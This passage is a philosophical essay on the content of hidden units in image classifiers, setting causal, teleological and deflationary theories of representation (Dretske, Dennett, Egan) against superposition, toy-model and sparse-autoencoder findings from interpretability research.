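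Balthazar's example is deliberately simple, and real constancy mechanisms use much more of the information in the light. But the general point still holds, because any visual system has to calculate its responses from what reaches the eye. The inputs that produce a given response therefore share some proximal property, even if it is only the property of producing that response. To answer this, Schulte needs to claim that such properties are usually very unnatural. The brightest-patch mechanism is an exception, but for R, the only way to describe the relevant class of pixel patterns without mentioning dogs or cars may be to write out the network's weights.

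A theory of perception that chooses the proximal content also can't count some illusions as errors. Suppose that the white surface receives illumination of 3 and the grey one 9. They reflect 3 and 4.5, so the mechanism treats the grey surface as white. Vision scientists call this an illusion. If the state represented only that the patch is the brightest in view, it would be true, and there would be no illusion to explain.

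### Constancy and tolerance in a network

Many image classifiers give the same answer for a dog photographed in bright and dim light, but they may do so without constancy mechanisms. Developers often brighten, darken, crop or flip the training photographs, and a network can learn to give the same answer for all the versions without working out anything about the lighting. Constancy requires more than this learned tolerance, because a constancy mechanism must also respond differently when the object's own properties differ, even if the images are alike.

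Balthazar's surfaces make the difference easy to calculate. Consider three invented units that signal "white patch". The *fixed* unit fires if the light from the patch is at least 5. The *tolerant* unit, trained to include dimmer white patches, fires if the light is at least 2.5. The *constant* unit compares the patch with the brightest patch in the photograph, and fires if

patch − 0.9 × brightest patch > 0.

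| Surface | Illumination | Light returned | Fixed unit | Tolerant unit | Constant unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6 | 6 | fires | fires | fires |
| Grey, beside it | 6 | 3 | silent | fires | silent |
| White | 3 | 3 | silent | fires | fires |
| Grey, beside it | 3 | 1.5 | silent | silent | silent |
| White, uneven light | 3 | 3 | silent | fires | silent |
| Grey, uneven light | 9 | 4.5 | silent | fires | fires |

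The tolerant unit fires at every white patch, but also at two of the three grey ones. It cannot distinguish a grey patch in bright light from a white one in dim light, because both return 3. The constant unit can distinguish them when the light is even, but makes mistakes when it is uneven. An ordinary network can easily do this calculation, since it is a weighted sum with one negative weight, and many networks already contain a step that picks out the highest value in a region.

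A test for constancy in a real network therefore needs matched pairs of images. For lighting, researchers could photograph or render surfaces of different colours that return the same light under different lamps. For size, they could use a dog 60 cm tall at a distance of 3 metres and a 12 cm model of it at 60 cm, which cast images of the same height. A unit that represents real size should respond differently to the two when the background gives enough clues to distance. Accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot replace this test, because a tolerant network may also be highly accurate. Recovering depth or lighting from a network's activations with a second program is not enough either. Hu and colleagues warn that information may be present in a network without affecting its behaviour.

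The dog-head detectors in InceptionV1 respond to heads facing either way, so two very different images produce the same response. This would satisfy Dretske's requirement of many inputs and one output. But the network achieves this tolerance by joining the two views with "or", which does not require computing an animal's shape or position in space. It is therefore doubtful whether this is a constancy mechanism in Schulte's sense, although the dividing line is not sharp.

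The same doubt applies to R, which fires at dogs in many positions and kinds of light. Its description does not specify whether it compares parts of the image to discount the lighting or just responds to a wide range of snouts. This difference in wiring decides whether R has distal content on Schulte's theory, but it does not matter on Neander's, because either way R responded to the patterns as a means of responding to dogs.

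### Whether a classifier represents only pictures

R's network has never received anything except image files, but this lack of direct contact with dogs does not prevent R from representing them. One might object that R represents only patterns of pixels, since the network would work the same way if somebody had made all its photographs with computer graphics. But the brain also receives nothing from a dog except the signals that the senses pass on. If receiving only signals meant representing only signals, the toad's cells could not represent worms, and people could not see chairs.

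A more careful version of the view is that R represents *pictures of dogs*. Its content is then "this picture shows a dog", which fits some cases better than "there is a dog here". R's firing is not a mistake when a photograph shows a dog that died years ago. If the training set included drawings labelled "dog", firing at a drawing was also a success, although no dog ever stood in front of a camera. The content still concerns dogs and not just pixels, because we cannot say what a picture shows without mentioning the object.

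A better way to compare the toad with R's network is by what counts as success for each. A toad that catches a piece of cardboard gets no food, however much the cardboard looks like a worm. R's network succeeds in training when its answer matches a label, and the person who wrote the label often had only the same photograph to go on. Suppose that a fox looks exactly like a dog in one photograph. Training rewards R for firing if somebody labelled the photograph "dog" by looking at it, but penalises R for the same response to the same pixels if a zookeeper who knew the animal labelled it "fox".

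The source of the labels therefore affects how far along the chain R's content can reach. Labels based on knowledge of the animals connect R's success with the animals themselves, while those based only on the photographs connect it with what people can see in a photograph, which usually, but not always, matches the animal. Even with labels of the second kind, "this picture looks like a picture of a dog" describes R's success better than any list of pixel patterns, because it explains why those patterns received the same label.

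How the network uses the signal could extend the content further. A commenter in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests judging whether someone has correctly identified a horse by what they then expect, such as how it will look from another angle or in different light, or how it will react to a carrot. A plain classifier makes no such predictions, but suppose R's network controlled a moving camera and had learned to predict the next view. If a cardboard dog and a real one produced the same first image, R would fire at both, but the prediction based on "dog" would fail as soon as the camera moved round the cardboard.

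## The view that no single content is there to be found

The theories so far disagree about what R represents, but they all assume that some fact settles it. Daniel Dennett (1988) rejects that assumption in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. His main example is a part from a drinks machine.

### The coin detector that moved to Panama

"Two-bitser" is Dennett's name for the part of an American vending machine that checks coins. When someone inserts a US quarter, the two-bitser enters a certain physical state and accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs, called slugs, put it in the same state, and may do so as reliably as quarters. Accepting a slug counts as a mistake only because the people who make, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

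Now suppose someone moves the device to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, so standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. The device enters the same state for a quarter-balboa as for a US quarter, and in Panama that is the right response. A US quarter now counts as a slug. The device is internally unchanged, and nothing inside it would distinguish it from one built to order for the Panamanian government.

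Dennett also asks whether the device, after ten years of detecting quarters, correctly detects the first quarter-balboa or mistakes it for a quarter. He agrees with Millikan that the answer depends on why the device is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first response is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, though later responses will have meaning once people start to rely on it. Dennett thinks these are just sensible ways of talking about the device, and that there is no deeper fact about what its responses mean.

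Fodor called the example irrelevant because a coin detector has only derived content, like the word "dog" beside a network's output. Dennett claims, controversially, that people are no different. Suppose another planet has "schmorses", which only biologists with special equipment can distinguish from horses, and Jones, who comes from Earth, sees one. He could be described as falsely believing that he sees a horse or as truly believing that he sees a schmorse. Fodor and Dretske think there is a fact about which he believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett doubts this and argues that the problem of error arises only for philosophers who insist on such a fact.

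R could be moved in the same way. Suppose a wildlife charity in a region without dogs installs R's network in its cameras, changing the label "dog" to "fox" but leaving the weights as they were. R misses most foxes, so it is a poor fox detector, but when it fires at one it now helps the program give the right answer. If a visitor brings a dog, R's response contributes to a mistake.

Dennett's example is a good argument against the idea that a detector's content lies inside it, but defenders of theories based on history or use already reject that idea. They can say that R acquired its content in training, or that the charity has given the network's output a new function. The example does show that these theories leave some cases open, such as the first days in Panama. But an unclear boundary does not prove that there is no difference between the two sides, just as children differ from adults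 even though nobody can name the day on which one becomes the other.

### Egan's distinction between theory and gloss

Egan reaches a similar conclusion from the way scientists explain perception. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, treats the vehicles of representation as real but holds that content depends partly on what is useful to researchers. She distinguishes the "theory proper", which explains an ability, from the "gloss", which describes the explanation in familiar terms. According to Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, she includes these things in the theory proper:

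- the mathematical function that the system computes;
- the steps and structures that compute it;
- facts about how the system's states vary with things in its normal environment.

One of Egan's examples is David Marr's theory of vision. Part of the visual system smooths the image on the retina and calculates how sharply the brightness changes from point to point. In our world, sharp changes often occur where one surface ends and another begins, so this calculation helps animals see edges. In a very different world, the same calculation might not help. Egan thinks these facts fully explain the ability to see edges, and that saying this part of the visual system "represents edges" summarises them without adding anything.

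In her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan explains that a gloss, or summary of what a state represents, lets people assess the state for accuracy. But the state is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a gloss, and researchers choose the gloss partly for their own purposes. For example, a neuron's firing may vary with faces and also with any pattern of two dots above a curved line. Researchers who study how people recognise one another will say that the firing represents faces.

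The failures of other theories are some of the best evidence for Egan's view. She wrote in a comment on Gualtiero's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about attempts to explain content scientifically, that no available theory identifies contents as precise as people assume. Her example was cows and undetached parts of cows, which is much like Cohen's aardvarks. Egan's *Content is pragmatic* argues that even Shea's theory gets a determinate content only by relying on researchers' purposes.

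Dan Ryder replied in the blog discussion that we most naturally explain why selection favoured a tracking system by mentioning whole objects. Similarly, physicists say that protons attract electrons, not that undetached parts of protons do. This is a reasonable answer about cow parts, but it helps less with R, because both dogs and car fronts belong in a natural explanation of R's training.

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies call the two halves of Egan's view "uneasy bedfellows". In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan complains that they accuse her of calling content a gloss just to avoid explaining it. She answers that researchers' purposes only supplement the objective facts, so researchers can't assign whatever content they like and couldn't, for example, reasonably call R a teapot detector.

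### Indeterminate, disjunctive or absent

The statement that R has no single content could mean that the facts leave several candidates open, that R's one content contains an "or", or that R has no content at all. These claims have different consequences for error:

| Claim about R | R fires at a dog | At a car front | At a fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing settles whether it means "dog" or "dog or car front" | true | unsettled | false |
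| It means "dog or car front" | true | true | false |
| It has no content | neither | neither | neither |

If the only candidates are "dog" and "dog or car front", R's response to a fox is false on both, so it is an error even though R's content is indeterminate. Whether a response is an error is indeterminate only when the response is true on one candidate and false on another. Facchin argues in *Troubles with mathematical contents* that misrepresentation requires determinate content, and that open-ended disjunctions make misrepresentation highly problematic at best. That is a serious problem for a theory that can't limit the list of candidates, but not for one that leaves only two.

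A disjunctive content can be perfectly determinate. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, imagine a neural state that means "red or moving left". It is correct when it occurs in response to something green that is moving left, so it does not mean "red". They contrast this with a single vehicle that has several separate contents. Suppose that two neurons fire at rates that depend on a colour value *X* and a motion value *Y*:

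*n*₁ = ½*X* + ½*Y*  and  *n*₂ = ½*X* − ½*Y*.

Neither rate alone determines the colour or the motion, but their sum, *n*₁ + *n*₂, gives the colour value *X*, and their difference, *n*₁ − *n*₂, gives the motion value *Y*. If the rates are 4 and 2, the colour value is 6 and the motion value is 2. The pair carries both values at once, and the colour value could be correct while the motion value is wrong. Hacohen and Vishne describe a similar result from a 2013 experiment in which monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of flashing dots. The same group of neurons carried information about both, whichever the monkeys were judging.

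They argue that to represent colour is to represent *only* colour, so the pair can represent colour relative to one function and motion relative to another. Both functions exist in nature, and only a researcher can consider one without the other. They compare this to a person who is legally married to one partner in one country and to a different partner in another. But the comparison seems to count against them, because both marriages are legal facts whether or not anyone considers one country alone. In the same way, R could mean "dog" for one output and "car front" for the other even if no researcher considers either output alone.

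Some philosophers also defend the claim that there is no content. On the radical enactive view, not all cognition depends on states with content. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues from this position that if talk of representations is just convenient labelling, the main reason for believing in representations disappears. Egan does not go that far. According to a review of her book on the British Society for the Philosophy of Science website, she gives vehicles a "mathematical content", meaning the values they stand for in a computation. On this view, R's activation might stand for the number 2.8, but it would represent a dog only in a gloss.

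### Content as part of the explanation

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two tests for whether content belongs in the theory proper. First, scientists must use content to distinguish one state from another, so that a change of content would change the system. Second, facts about the system, not the needs of readers, must determine what the content is. He argues that a 2017 study of monkeys' face cells by Le Chang and Doris Tsao passes both.

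Chang and Tsao marked the positions of features on 200 photographs of faces. They then described faces with 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance, which includes the texture and colour of the skin. In their model, a cell multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds the results:

response = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*f*₅₀.

Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but they all do the same kind of calculation. Heemskerk concludes that only their contents distinguish the two types. One could object that their weights also differ, but he answers that the weights explain nothing about recognising faces until we know which property of a face each number measures.

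He also limits content to what later parts of the brain can use. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the neurons that receive its signal treat any higher rate as 50. A researcher could recover the colour from the firing, but the brain could not. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells, so those cells carry information about faces. Heemskerk acknowledges that further tests are needed to show that the monkey's brain extracts it.

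The study makes a good case that the explanation has to mention properties of faces. But Egan's theory proper already includes facts about how a system's states vary with the environment. Heemskerk objects that such facts are too broad, since faces also occur with hands, which play no part in recognising a face. His narrower relation is an improvement, but it only specifies what a cell responds to and what the brain can extract. It doesn't determine when a response is false.

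It also does not lead to contents like "dog". Heemskerk thinks that saying the cells represent faces is only a gloss, because Chang and Tsao never defined "face" precisely. By the same standard, R might represent certain measurable patterns of snout, fur and grille, and "dog" would be a gloss. R's response to a perfectly doglike fox would then be correct, as it is on Neander's theory.

### Can there be errors without content?

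Egan can explain some failures as mistakes in computation. If someone's hand overshoots a cup, for example, the brain may have miscalculated the distance. Facchin objects that image classifiers make mistakes even when all their calculations are correct. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly, sometimes by a single pixel, that people usually don't notice, but a network confidently mislabels it. The same image often fools other networks in the same way, even though their weights and numbers of layers differ.

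Facchin argues that the numbers inside the networks can't explain a pattern of errors the networks share, since those numbers differ between networks. In his view, the explanations researchers offer refer to things in the world. One of his examples is a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, in which people guessed well above chance which labels machines would give to such images. Zhou and Firestone suggested that the networks fail to distinguish *looking like* a thing from *looking to be* that thing. For example, a plush toy can look like a tiger without looking to be one.

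Networks with different weights can still respond to the same patterns, which weakens this argument. Facchin also discusses an explanation by Ilyas and colleagues, that networks rely on patterns that predict the labels but can be disrupted by small changes to the image. This could fit into Egan's theory proper as a fact about the environment, although Facchin points out that what counts as a "small" change depends on human judgements of similarity. He is right that a network can do its arithmetic correctly and still give a wrong answer. But the error is in the label, and the label's derived content doesn't settle what any hidden unit represents.

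Facchin also argues that mathematical content is no more determinate than the ordinary kind. He describes a device with two signals, @ and #, which outputs @ only when both of its inputs are @. The device computes "and" if @ means "true", but "or" if @ means "false". Nothing in the device determines which interpretation is correct, and adding more machinery of the same kind would not help. Heemskerk thinks some indeterminacy is harmless for both kinds of content, provided it doesn't affect the explanation.

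A more general worry is that if errors exist only relative to a gloss, a researcher could remove R's error by describing R as a detector of "dogs or foxes". Egan could reply that this gloss would be a bad one for explaining why the network mislabels foxes, because it counts R as correct when that happens. But the gloss would then be unhelpful rather than false, which won't satisfy people who think R would be wrong about the fox even if nobody had ever studied R.

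### Many ways to divide a network

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends a related pluralism about the parts of a network. It rejects the assumption of "One True Decomposition", a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists treat a neuron's firing as one step when they explain the brain, but as a process with many parts when they explain the cell, and neither description is more real. Similarly, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether researchers want to control its outputs or to understand how it handles new inputs. If a sparse autoencoder finds more items with one setting than with another, that doesn't have to mean researchers have yet to discover the true set of parts.

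This seems to support Dennett and Egan, but it concerns vehicles, and Williams and colleagues treat the question of what determines content separately. We can divide a page into letters, words or sentences, depending on our purpose, without changing what the word "dog" means. Likewise, a researcher can treat either R alone or R and the fur unit together as one part of the network. On the theories based on use, R may mean "dog or car front", while the pair may mean "dog". These contents differ because the parts differ, and each part has only one content.

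Pluralism about content would require the *same* part to have different contents for different purposes. Egan argues for something close to this, but pluralism does not follow from there being many useful ways to divide a network. Researchers could agree on every part and still disagree about whether R means "dog".

### Describing R without content

A researcher can describe and predict what R does without assuming that R has a content. Suppose she reports only how often R fires at dogs, car fronts and foxes, and that it raises the "dog" and "car" scores. With the weights and the training records, she can still calculate R's response to any photograph and predict what would happen if she switched R off. She can also say that R's responses to car fronts help the network give the right answers, while its responses to foxes lead to wrong ones.

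But she can no longer say which part of the network is in error. Suppose she wants to stop the network from labeling foxes as dogs. She could connect a unit for upright ears to R, so that R stops firing at foxes, or connect it directly to the "dog" output, so that R no longer triggers that output for foxes. If R means "dog or car front", the change to R corrects an error, while the change to the output leaves the error in place and compensates for it. If R has no content, the two changes differ only in their wiring, since both produce the same answer. She also can't say whether R is a dog detector that misfires at car fronts or a detector of both, except by asking which description is more useful.

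She could still *give* R a content. If she connected R to a warning light and told her colleagues that the light meant "dog", its signals for foxes and car fronts would be false. As with the coin detector, they would be false because of how people had agreed to use the device.

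## Is the single neuron the right bearer of content?

Most of the theories so far treat R, a single unit, as the vehicle and ask what it represents. But dogs and car fronts might each have their own vehicle made up of many units, with R included in both. R's mixed causes would then not have to give it a content. The lower left bar of a digit on a digital clock lights up for 0, 2, 6 and 8, but nobody takes the bar to mean "0 or 2 or 6 or 8". The digits have meanings, and the bar is a part that four of them share. Shea similarly holds that patterns across a layer, rather than single nodes, represent.

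### Features as directions

The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, one for each unit. We can picture the list as an arrow in a space that has one dimension per unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from the hypothesis that each feature of the input has its own direction in this space. By a feature they mean, roughly, a property such as a curve or a floppy ear, though they admit that they have no satisfactory definition. If the features are present to degrees *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, the layer's activations are

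*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + *x*₃*W*₃ + …,

where *W*₁ is the direction for the first feature, *W*₂ the direction for the second, and so on. In superposition there are more features than units, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

The smallest useful example has three features and only two units. Suppose the features are dogs, car fronts and trees, and their directions are 120 degrees apart, like lines from the centre of a triangle to its corners:

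| What is present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Car front | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Tree | 0 | −1 |

Unit 2 has the same activation for a dog and a car front, so a researcher who looked only at unit 2 would call it mixed. A later part of the network can still pick out dogs by calculating

dog score = 0.87 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2

and turning negative results into zero. The score is 1 for a dog. For a car front or a tree it is −0.5, which becomes 0. Similar sums pick out car fronts and trees.

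The arrangement works less well when features occur together. If a dog and a car front are both present, the activations are 0 and 1, and those two features each score only 0.5. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out and every score is 0. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely appear in the same picture.

Whether a unit looks mixed can also depend on how the triangle is rotated. If we rotate it by 30 degrees, so that the dog direction lies along unit 1, then unit 1 has a positive activation only for dogs and unit 2 only for car fronts. If we adjust the sums to match, the scores stay the same. Many real layers can't be rotated freely in this way, because the network applies a function to each unit separately, such as ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for units in such layers. These units are not an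 arbitrary choice of axes, but the features still don't have to line up with them.

### The toy-model experiments

To find out whether training would produce superposition, Elhage and colleagues built small networks that had to squeeze a list of invented features, *x*, into fewer numbers, *h*, and then restore the list:

*h* = *Wx*, and restored list = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Here *W*ᵀ is the weight table *W* with its rows and columns exchanged, and *b* is a list of adjustable constants. Each feature was absent with a chosen probability and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. Training reduced the squared differences between the original and restored lists, counting errors more heavily for features the researchers had marked as important.

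When 20 features had to fit into five numbers, a version without the ReLU stored only the five most important. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were usually present, but as features became rarer, it stored more than five, at first by giving pairs of features opposite directions. When five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, had to fit into two numbers, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

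Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself. For directions of length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the feature's direction and every feature's direction, including its own. In the triangle this gives 1 ÷ (1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The values from trained networks clustered at ⅔, ½, ⅖ and a few other fractions that match simple geometric shapes.

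The pentagon allows an error that has nothing to do with look-alikes or electrodes. Let A, B and C be neighbouring directions of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. If A and C are both fully present and B is absent, then

A + C = 0.62 × B.

When A and C appear together, they produce the same activations as B alone at 62% of full strength, so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. If the features occur independently, A and C appear together on only 0.25% of inputs, so the false signal causes little error overall.

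The crude causal theory implies that the pattern means "B, or A and C together", and is therefore true, although it seems natural to call it a false signal of B. The disjunction problem therefore arises for directions as well as for neurons, even when we know every direction exactly. We can answer it in the toy model because the researchers listed the features and trained the network to restore B, but nobody has such a list for a real network.

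The experiments show that training can produce superposition. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 comes from the network's connections and is more indirect.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

One other reason a neuron can respond to unrelated things is that the features lie at right angles to each other but don't line up with individual neurons. For example, Hacohen and Vishne imagined two neurons that together carry a colour value and a motion value. There are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, yet both neurons respond to both colour and motion.

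A neuron may also carry out one step of a calculation. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

*x* × *y* = ¼(*x* + *y*)² − ¼(*x* − *y*)².

A unit that computes the first term activates strongly when either number is large. A researcher who varied *x* and *y* one at a time might report that the unit means "large *x* or large *y*", but its activation depends on their sum, and the next step needs that sum.

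In other cases people may lack the concept that unites a unit's inputs. Someone who knew no thermodynamics might find a unit whose activation rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix. The unit would seem to respond to two unrelated things, although both changes increase entropy. The unit for vertical rails, which responds to cradles, buses and fire escapes, is a visual example.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that some mixed neurons compute a relation between their causes. A neuron in a language model that responds to both "late" and "party" might be computing something like "fashionable". To test this, Claflin took a sparse autoencoder for a language model and added a component that combines its features. Training the two together reduced the error in reconstructing the model's activations by 41.3%, compared with the autoencoder alone. But in an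 earlier version that trained them one after the other, 95.5% of the component's correction to the reconstruction came from plain weighted sums, some of which a much larger dictionary might have learned. The experiment therefore gives limited support to the idea that a typical mixed neuron computes a relation.

Which vehicle carries the content depends on the explanation. In the colour and motion example, the directions carry the separate values. The unit that computes a sum or tracks entropy seems to be a vehicle itself, with a single content that was not apparent from the list of its causes.

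### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features have directions that do not match the units, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this by learning a large dictionary of directions. Sharma trained one on the aircraft classifier mentioned earlier, whose last feature layer produces 768 activations at each of 49 positions in a photograph. The autoencoder converts each list of 768 activations, *h*, into a list of 8,192 numbers, *z*, and then back into an approximate copy, *ĥ*:

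*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), and *ĥ* = *W*ₐ*z* + *b*ₐ.

The weights *W*ₑ and *W*ₐ are separate, as are the constants *b*ₑ and *b*ₐ. Each number in *z* is the activation of one dictionary item, and each column of *W*ₐ is that item's direction. The copy is therefore a weighted sum of directions plus a constant, in line with the hypothesis about features. Training adjusts the weights and constants to reduce

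loss = mean squared difference between *h* and *ĥ* + 0.01 × mean of the numbers in *z*.

The first part of the loss makes the copy accurate. The second penalizes activity, so the autoencoder learns to leave most of the items at zero for any one position.

On test photographs, Sharma's copies accounted for 99.78% of the variation in the original activations. This does not show that the items match features the classifier uses, because the loss does not measure what the classifier does with its activations. One item responded mainly to the windows of business jets and another to the windows of airliners, but an item that fired only on Dash 8 aircraft responded to a landing-gear strut, various parts of the fuselage and areas near the engine.

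*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) makes a broader comparison, using networks that process both images and text. It scores each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, as measured by a separate image network. Dictionaries 4 or 16 times as wide as the original layer yielded more high-scoring units than dictionaries of the same width, and the pattern was very similar whichever of two image networks was used for scoring.

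The scores are less dependable. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that they vary strongly with the choice of judge. Some image networks represent all pictures as vectors that point in similar directions, which inflates the scores. A high score may therefore partly reflect the judge, and it is not an absolute measure of how many things an item responds to.

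### Mixtures and gaps among the learned items

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists splitting, absorption and instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders. Most of the detailed evidence below comes from language models, so the rates of these failures may differ in image networks.

Splitting happens when one item in a small dictionary becomes several narrower items in a larger one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite an item for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into separate items for letters, digits and encoded text. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), the larger dictionary may have no general item left, and the problem gets worse as the dictionary grows. If an item for dogs split into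 items for terriers, poodles and other breeds, no single item would represent "dog". To say that the whole group represents "dog", we would need a reason to include the terrier item and leave out an item for foxes.

Absorption leaves gaps in an item's responses. To see why training favours it, suppose that a network represents a poodle by adding two directions of length 1, one for "dog" and one for "poodle", at right angles to each other. An autoencoder can copy this in two ways:

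- It can use a "dog" item and a "poodle" item, each with an activation of 1. The activations add up to 2.
- It can use one item that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

The copies are equally accurate, but using a single item adds less to the loss. Training therefore favours a "poodle" item that includes everything about dogs, and a general "dog" item that does not fire for poodles. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this absorption lowers the loss when one feature occurs only together with another. In an example from *Tree SAE*, an item for female names does not fire for "Lily" because another item covers that name.

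The autoencoder's "dog" item, which stays silent for poodles, could mean "dog" and fail to detect poodles, or it could mean "dog other than a poodle". The second reading correlates better with the item's firing. A theory based on selection also seems to support it, since silence for poodles lowered the autoencoder's loss during training. But the classifier's own training may never have favoured ignoring poodles. An item's history therefore cannot simply be substituted for the history of the network it describes, and the item may be more like a measuring instrument than a part of that network.

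The same penalty on active items leads large dictionaries to combine independent features. Leask and colleagues give the example of shapes that can be red, green or blue, and circular, square or triangular. A dictionary of six items can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can describe it with a single "blue square" item, which incurs a smaller penalty.

To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in a dictionary for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It rewrote a direction for Albert Einstein as a sum of components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It used about four components per direction on average and explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

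Small dictionaries have the opposite fault of omitting items. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 items, they found that 657 items in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. Adding such items to the smaller dictionary generally improved its reconstructions of the model's activations. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic items, and they are unsure whether such a list exists. If researchers choose a dictionary size to suit their task, they also partly choose which items are available to bear content.

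Even at a fixed dictionary size, the items depend on the random seed used in training. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, each with a dictionary of 16,384 items. They counted an item as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had an item within about 45 degrees of the same direction. About 52% of the items reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, but about 10% reappeared in 5% of them or fewer.

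In every dictionary, the unstable items together still occupied much the same lower-dimensional region of activation space. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east, the other north-east and north-west. If the unstable items are like this, the region is a better candidate for the vehicle than any direction within it. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable item. The unstable items also contributed much less than the stable ones to reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

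A convincing description of a feature does not show that the feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score highly.

Some items also respond to things that their descriptions leave out. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined dictionaries for the language model Llama 3.1. An automatic program had labelled one item "references to coffee", but the item also fired on "coffin", because both words contain the letters "coff". The response to "coffin" is an error if the item represents coffee, but correct if it represents those letters. When they suppressed the item, the model wrote "casket" where it would have written "coffin". This supports the second reading, because the two words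 have nearly the same meaning but different spellings.

An item in an earlier layer also had a label about coffee, but it fired on German and Japanese passages about coffee, so it can't represent only the letters "coff". Another item, labelled as referring to exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fired on the exposure of a photograph. Ronge and colleagues ask whether that item combines several concepts or merely has a bad description. The same question arose about R's response to dogs and car fronts.

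### Why the fox remains

Changing the vehicle does help with R's response to car fronts. Suppose that R is in the same layer as the fur unit and the wheel unit, and that the three have these invented activations:

| Photograph | R | Fur unit | Wheel unit | Angle from the dog pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0 | 0° |
| Fox | 2.3 | 2.7 | 0 | about 3° |
| Car front | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | about 61° |

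R's activation is higher for the car front than for the dog, but the whole activation patterns point in clearly different directions. Measured along the dog direction, the dog scores 4.1, the fox 3.5 and the car front 2.0. A detector that fires when this score exceeds 3 would respond to the dog and the fox but not to the car front. If this direction is the vehicle of content, car fronts do not trigger it, so its content does not need an "or" to cover them.

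But the fox pattern points in almost the same direction as the dog pattern. On the crude causal theory, the direction therefore means "dog or fox", and its response to the fox is true. A higher threshold would exclude this fox, but also any dog that produced a weaker signal than the fox. An extra unit that detects upright ears might separate most foxes from dogs. The network would then make fewer mistakes, but we would still need to explain why its remaining responses to foxes were mistakes.

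The same problem arises if the whole population of units bears the content. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) defends the view that language models capture a word's meaning by its distances from other words, not by its absolute position. Two models with different numbers of units could then capture the same meanings. On a similar view of images, the dog pattern would represent dogs because of its distances from the patterns for wolves, foxes, cars and everything else. These distances would reflect the fact that foxes resemble dogs more than cars do, but they would not determine at what point a response to something doglike becomes false.

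The response to the fox can still be an error because training penalised it and because the "dog" output is wrong when it relies on that response. Both reasons apply to a direction or a population as well as they did to R. The choice of vehicle determines which causes have to be sorted into correct and incorrect ones, but sorting them still requires a theory of content.

### When a mixed unit is a single vehicle

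Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice between neuron, direction and population as a hypothesis to test. The evidence is mixed. In one part of monkeys' brains, researchers could still read off details of a task after leaving out the neurons that responded selectively to those details, which favours the population. But other researchers found single units in image networks that both matched a recognisable concept and, when manipulated, changed the network's behaviour.

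Evidence that dogs and car fronts share some visual property, and that R responds to that property wherever it occurs, could support treating the single unit as the bearer of content. R would then be like the unit for vertical rails. Finding the same mixture in separately trained networks would be weaker evidence, since superposition might produce the same pairing each time simply because dogs and car fronts rarely appear together.

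The best evidence on whether R bears content by itself would come from how the rest of the network uses it. A single unit passes on only a number, so R's output alone cannot show whether a dog or a car front produced it. The two outputs rely on the fur and wheel units to separate these cases. There would be better reason to treat R alone as a vehicle of content if some later part of the network used its signal without separating the cases, and succeeded in both because of that signal.

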